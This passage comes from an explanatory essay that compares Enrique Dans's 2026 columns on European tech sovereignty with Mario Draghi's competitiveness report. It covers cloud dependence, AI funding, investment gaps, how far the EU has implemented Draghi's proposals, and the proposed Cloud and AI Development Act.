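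Dans also expected difficulties, because the EU has a poor record of running innovation programmes quickly. He feared that a few large companies would take most of the money, and that start-ups that did benefit might still come under American ownership because Europe has too little venture capital. He wanted large cross-border projects instead of more small pilots.

In March 2026 Dans wrote that Europe had too often confused sovereignty with regulation. He said Spain had plenty of strategy documents but lacked clear priorities and follow-through. He named three areas that should become an obsession for its politicians and its budget:

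- Infrastructure and public purchasing: Spain should keep critical data, such as health, court and tax records, under European governance. It should write public contracts so that it never depends on a single supplier or gets stuck with closed formats.
- Industrial supply chains: Spain should specialise in parts of the chip industry such as design, photonics, advanced packaging and testing. In batteries and renewable energy it should build up the whole chain, from raw materials to recycling, or it will only install imported parts.
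- Economic diplomacy: Spain should negotiate with both Washington and Beijing, an approach he calls "active neutrality". It should ask the Americans for reciprocity and legal guarantees, and accept Chinese investment without becoming dependent on it.

His most practical idea, from the same column, is that real sovereignty means making it cheaper to change supplier, technology or partner. A government can test this, for example by asking how long a hospital would need to move its records off an American cloud.

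Dans would let American providers do this work if they accept European rules. But a contract with a Spanish ministry can't override American laws that apply to data held abroad. Encryption can protect stored records if only the ministry holds the keys, but it can't keep a service running if the provider withdraws it. Spain would therefore have to pay for a second supplier, outside American jurisdiction, for its most critical services.

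In April 2026 Dans wrote that Europe wants independence but doesn't want to give up the comfort of depending on others. European companies rent American cloud services because these are often better and cheaper, and start-ups build on OpenAI's or Google's models because they work. Spain presents itself as a centre for AI, but its claim rests largely on hosting foreign-owned data centres.

Dans rejects self-sufficiency and thinks Europe should focus on selected areas. His examples are industrial uses of AI, public digital infrastructure, open standards, and models that take better account of privacy and transparency. He also wants Europe to accept failures and back its own champions with worldwide ambitions. His examples don't include chips and batteries, which he had told Spain to obsess over four weeks earlier. Since he asks Europe to focus, he should say which of these areas comes first.

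### What Draghi found

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) at the Commission's request. None of Dans's three columns mentions the report, so agreement between the two men doesn't mean that Dans endorses it.

Draghi traces most of Europe's growing productivity gap with the United States to digital technology. Outside the main technology sectors, EU productivity grew about as fast as American productivity between 2000 and 2019. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies are European. All six American companies then worth more than €1 trillion had been founded in the previous fifty years, but no EU company started from scratch in that period was worth more than €100 billion.

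He describes a vicious circle in which European companies invest in mature technologies, where there is less left to discover, and because few new industries emerge, investment stays in the mature ones. Car makers have dominated European research spending for two decades, while the biggest spenders in the United States changed from car and drug companies to software and hardware companies and then to digital ones.

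Draghi also gives figures for the dependence that Dans describes. Three American companies hold over 65% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider holds 2%. About 70% of the foundation models developed since 2017, large models that developers use to build other products, come from the United States. American companies attract 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, and EU companies attract 6%.

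Funds in the EU raise only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States. Draghi goes further than Dans by arguing that European companies also seek less of it, because a divided market gives them less room to grow. If he is right, more capital alone won't keep start-ups out of American ownership, because many would still want to move to the larger US market.

Draghi is nearly as critical of regulation as Dans. He counts around 100 EU laws on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks, and complains that many of the laws are precautionary, such as the AI Act's extra duties for models above a threshold of computing power. He argues that mainly large companies, often from outside Europe, can afford to comply. But he also says the EU has no common method for measuring what its rules cost, so it's unclear from his report how much of the gap they explain.

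### What Draghi would do

Draghi estimates that Europe needs at least €750–800 billion in extra investment every year, for clean energy and defence as well as digital technology. That was 4.4–4.7% of the EU's GDP in 2023. By comparison, the Marshall Plan, the American aid that helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War, came to 1–2% of GDP a year.

Private investors have historically supplied about four-fifths of productive investment in Europe. According to the Commission's model, their cost of capital would have to fall by about 2.5 percentage points for them to do so again without help. Draghi expects better capital markets to lower it by much less, so he wants governments to add incentives and invest directly. Part of the money would come from common borrowing, with the EU selling bonds on behalf of all its members, as it did for its pandemic recovery fund. He would tie the bonds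 to specific projects and require stricter rules on national debt.

He also proposes a legal status called the "Innovative European Company". A start-up that chose it would have one digital identity recognised by every member state. It would follow the same company and insolvency law across the EU, along with some common rules on tax and employment, and could open subsidiaries without incorporating separately in each country. This would remove some of the barriers Dans complains about.

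For AI, Draghi recommends opening more of Europe's public supercomputers to developers. Small companies could get computing time in exchange for shares or royalties. He also wants companies in ten sectors, including cars, energy and health care, to pool data and train models together, with some protection from competition law.

The table compares his main proposals with Dans's three columns.

| | Dans | Draghi |
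|---|---|---|
| American cloud | Allowed under European rules, but never as the only supplier | Too late to build full rivals, but Europe needs its own suppliers for sensitive uses |
| AI | Industrial uses and models that respect privacy | Industrial uses in ten sectors and more public computing power |
| Rules | A platform for innovation, with rights intact | 25% fewer reporting duties, and up to 50% fewer for small firms |
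| Company law | Not covered | An optional regime for the whole EU |
| Support for companies | European champions | Sectors, not chosen companies |
| Money | No total and no payer | €750–800 billion a year, partly from common borrowing |

### Champions and American technology

Dans and Draghi disagree most clearly about champions. Draghi warns that defending "national champions" can stifle competition and innovation, and wants governments to avoid picking winners. Dans means companies that compete worldwide, but a government would still have to choose which ones to back before it knows which will succeed. Dans doesn't explain how it would choose. His idea about public purchasing may be the best answer, because a ministry can say what it needs and let companies compete for the contract.

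They also differ on the United States. Draghi wrote before Donald Trump's second term and wanted low trade barriers for digital goods and services so that Europeans would keep access to the latest AI models and processors. Dans, writing in 2026, considers Washington an unpredictable partner and gives more weight to the danger of losing access. But he doesn't propose closing the market, and both would accept American technology for most ordinary purposes.

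### Is a billion euros a lot?

Dans called the size of Apply AI "not trivial", but it is nearly trivial next to Draghi's gap of €800 billion a year, which comes to a billion euros every eleven hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since much of the gap has nothing to do with AI.

The programme is also small compared with American spending on AI. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it expected to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in a single financial year, about seventy times the funding for the whole of Apply AI. In 2024, Draghi expected that training one next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, and $10 billion by the end of the decade.

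Apply AI is meant to spread the use of AI, though, and a company can adopt a model without training one. It may therefore be fairest to compare the budget with the number of possible users. The EU has 23 million companies, so a billion euros is about €43 for each, or roughly two months of an ordinary chatbot subscription for one employee. The programme can pay for demonstrations that other companies copy, but not for adoption across the economy. Dans is right to worry about scattered pilots, because a sum this small will achieve little if the Commission divides it among many sectors and 27 countries.

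### Who pays, and would more money work?

Dans ends his April column by saying that sovereignty has costs Europe doesn't yet seem willing to bear. He doesn't say whether he means higher taxes, common debt or cuts elsewhere. He also doesn't mention that if American cloud services are often better and cheaper, as he describes them, a European company that gives them up will pay more or get less than its competitors abroad. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, credits Draghi with trying to recognise the trade-offs in his plan, and Dans's programme would be stronger if he did the same.

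Draghi's funding proposals have met opposition from governments. Euronews (2025) reported that Sweden's representative, Jessica Rosencrantz, rejected new common borrowing and new EU revenues at a meeting of EU ministers in July 2025, saying, "There is no such thing as a free lunch." Funcas also sees political division and limited public funds as obstacles, and suggests letting groups of countries integrate at different speeds.

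Governments have less money to spare than when Draghi wrote. Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026) reports that the ECB estimates defence and the green and digital transitions need around €510 billion of public money a year. EU countries are expected to spend €454 billion on defence alone in 2026.

Other critics doubt that the money would help. Del Caz (2024) wrote *El informe Draghi* for Disenso, the foundation of the Spanish right-wing party Vox. He accepts that Draghi's diagnosis may be valid, but argues that Draghi prescribes the same debt, regulation, taxes and political intervention that have already failed. ITIF (2024), an American technology policy think tank, agrees that Europe lacks innovation and says flawed competition policy has made this worse, but calls Draghi's solutions a mixed bag.

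Draghi's own figures partly support these critics. Relative to GDP, European governments spend about as much on research and innovation as the American government, so the total can't be the main problem with public research. But only a tenth of the European money goes through the EU. The EU's fund for radically new technologies had €256 million in 2024, while DARPA, the American defence research agency, had $4.1 billion. This suggests Europe could get more from the money it already spends by concentrating it, as Dans and Draghi both want.

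Del Caz's objection is also too broad, because much of Draghi's plan needs no new public money. In *The Draghi report, two years on*, Díez Catalán, an economist at Spain's central bank, sorted the plan into 176 proposals and found that 53% require no additional public investment. He argues that the obstacle in most areas is getting 27 countries to agree. But the investment gap has grown to an estimated €1.2 trillion a year now that it includes higher defence needs.

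### What the EU has done since

The European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank, checks 383 of Draghi's recommendations against the laws the EU has actually adopted. Colliander (2026), in *Två år efter Draghirapporten*, gives its figures for full implementation:

| Date | Fully implemented |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 11.2% |
| January 2026 | 15.1% |
| July 2026 | 15.7% |

Including partly implemented recommendations raises the July figure to 41.3%. Other organisations divide the report differently and get different results. The Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, counts more than 550 recommendations and puts implementation at 30%. Vasques (2026), in *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows*, reported that the JEDI Draghi Tracker puts it at 26%, but with none of thirty key policies fully carried out by the EU.

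About two-thirds of the progress came from easier measures that the Commission could take alone, according to the Institut Montaigne. The EU had fully implemented only 3% of the more ambitious reforms, which need both the European Parliament and the member states. The company regime, called "EU Inc.", is among those still to come, and national leaders want it approved by the end of 2026, along with other reforms.

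Díez Catalán finds that the EU moves fastest where governments feel threatened. The share of defence measures at least partly in place rose from 22% to 53% in ten months, although analysts had rated defence the most politically difficult area. Progress on digital measures has slowed, even though the Elcano Royal Institute had identified several of them, including two in computing and AI, as quick wins. If this pattern holds, Dans is more likely to persuade governments by calling technological dependence a security problem than by complaining about late products.

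Draghi has become more impatient. In September 2025 he accused the EU of complacency, according to The Irish Times' *EU economy falls behind global rivals due to ‘complacency’, warns Mario Draghi* (2025). He also called for a pause on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, Particle News reported. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since postponed those rules, giving him much of what he wanted.

The European Commission's *La Comisión propone un paquete de soberanía tecnológica para reforzar la autonomía* (2026), published on 3 June, sets out the EU's main response to technological dependence. The package contains a proposed law on chips, another on cloud and AI, a strategy for open-source software, and a plan for digital technology in the energy system. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

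The sums are much larger than Apply AI's, but most of the money doesn't exist yet. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists targets for the investment the Commission hopes to attract:

- €120 billion more for semiconductors
- €200 billion for data centres by 2036
- €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for AI
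- €2 billion over seven years for open-source software

Public money is supposed to draw in private investors, who would have to supply much of the total. Even if all €422 billion arrived over ten years, that would be about €42 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of the gap Draghi originally estimated.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act follows one of Draghi's recommendations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). It would sort public bodies' cloud services into four levels, with stricter conditions for foreign suppliers at the higher ones. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. In November 2026, members of the European Parliament argued that it should increase European control and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

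Writing for the CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, Peters (2026) argues in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* that the proposal treats foreign companies unfairly and would divide the market. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think it would probably change very little. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall into the lowest level, and American cloud companies could still take part in the second level through "sovereign cloud" arrangements. The third level generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could later make exceptions for particular countries. The assessment also leaves out hardware.

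Dans would probably object less to American companies at the second level than Warso and Irion do, since he accepts them under European rules. But he also insists that no public body should depend on a single supplier, and the draft law only calls for authorities to consider using several. Warso and Irion want to make using several suppliers the default, which would bring the law much closer to his idea that sovereignty means being able to switch suppliers.
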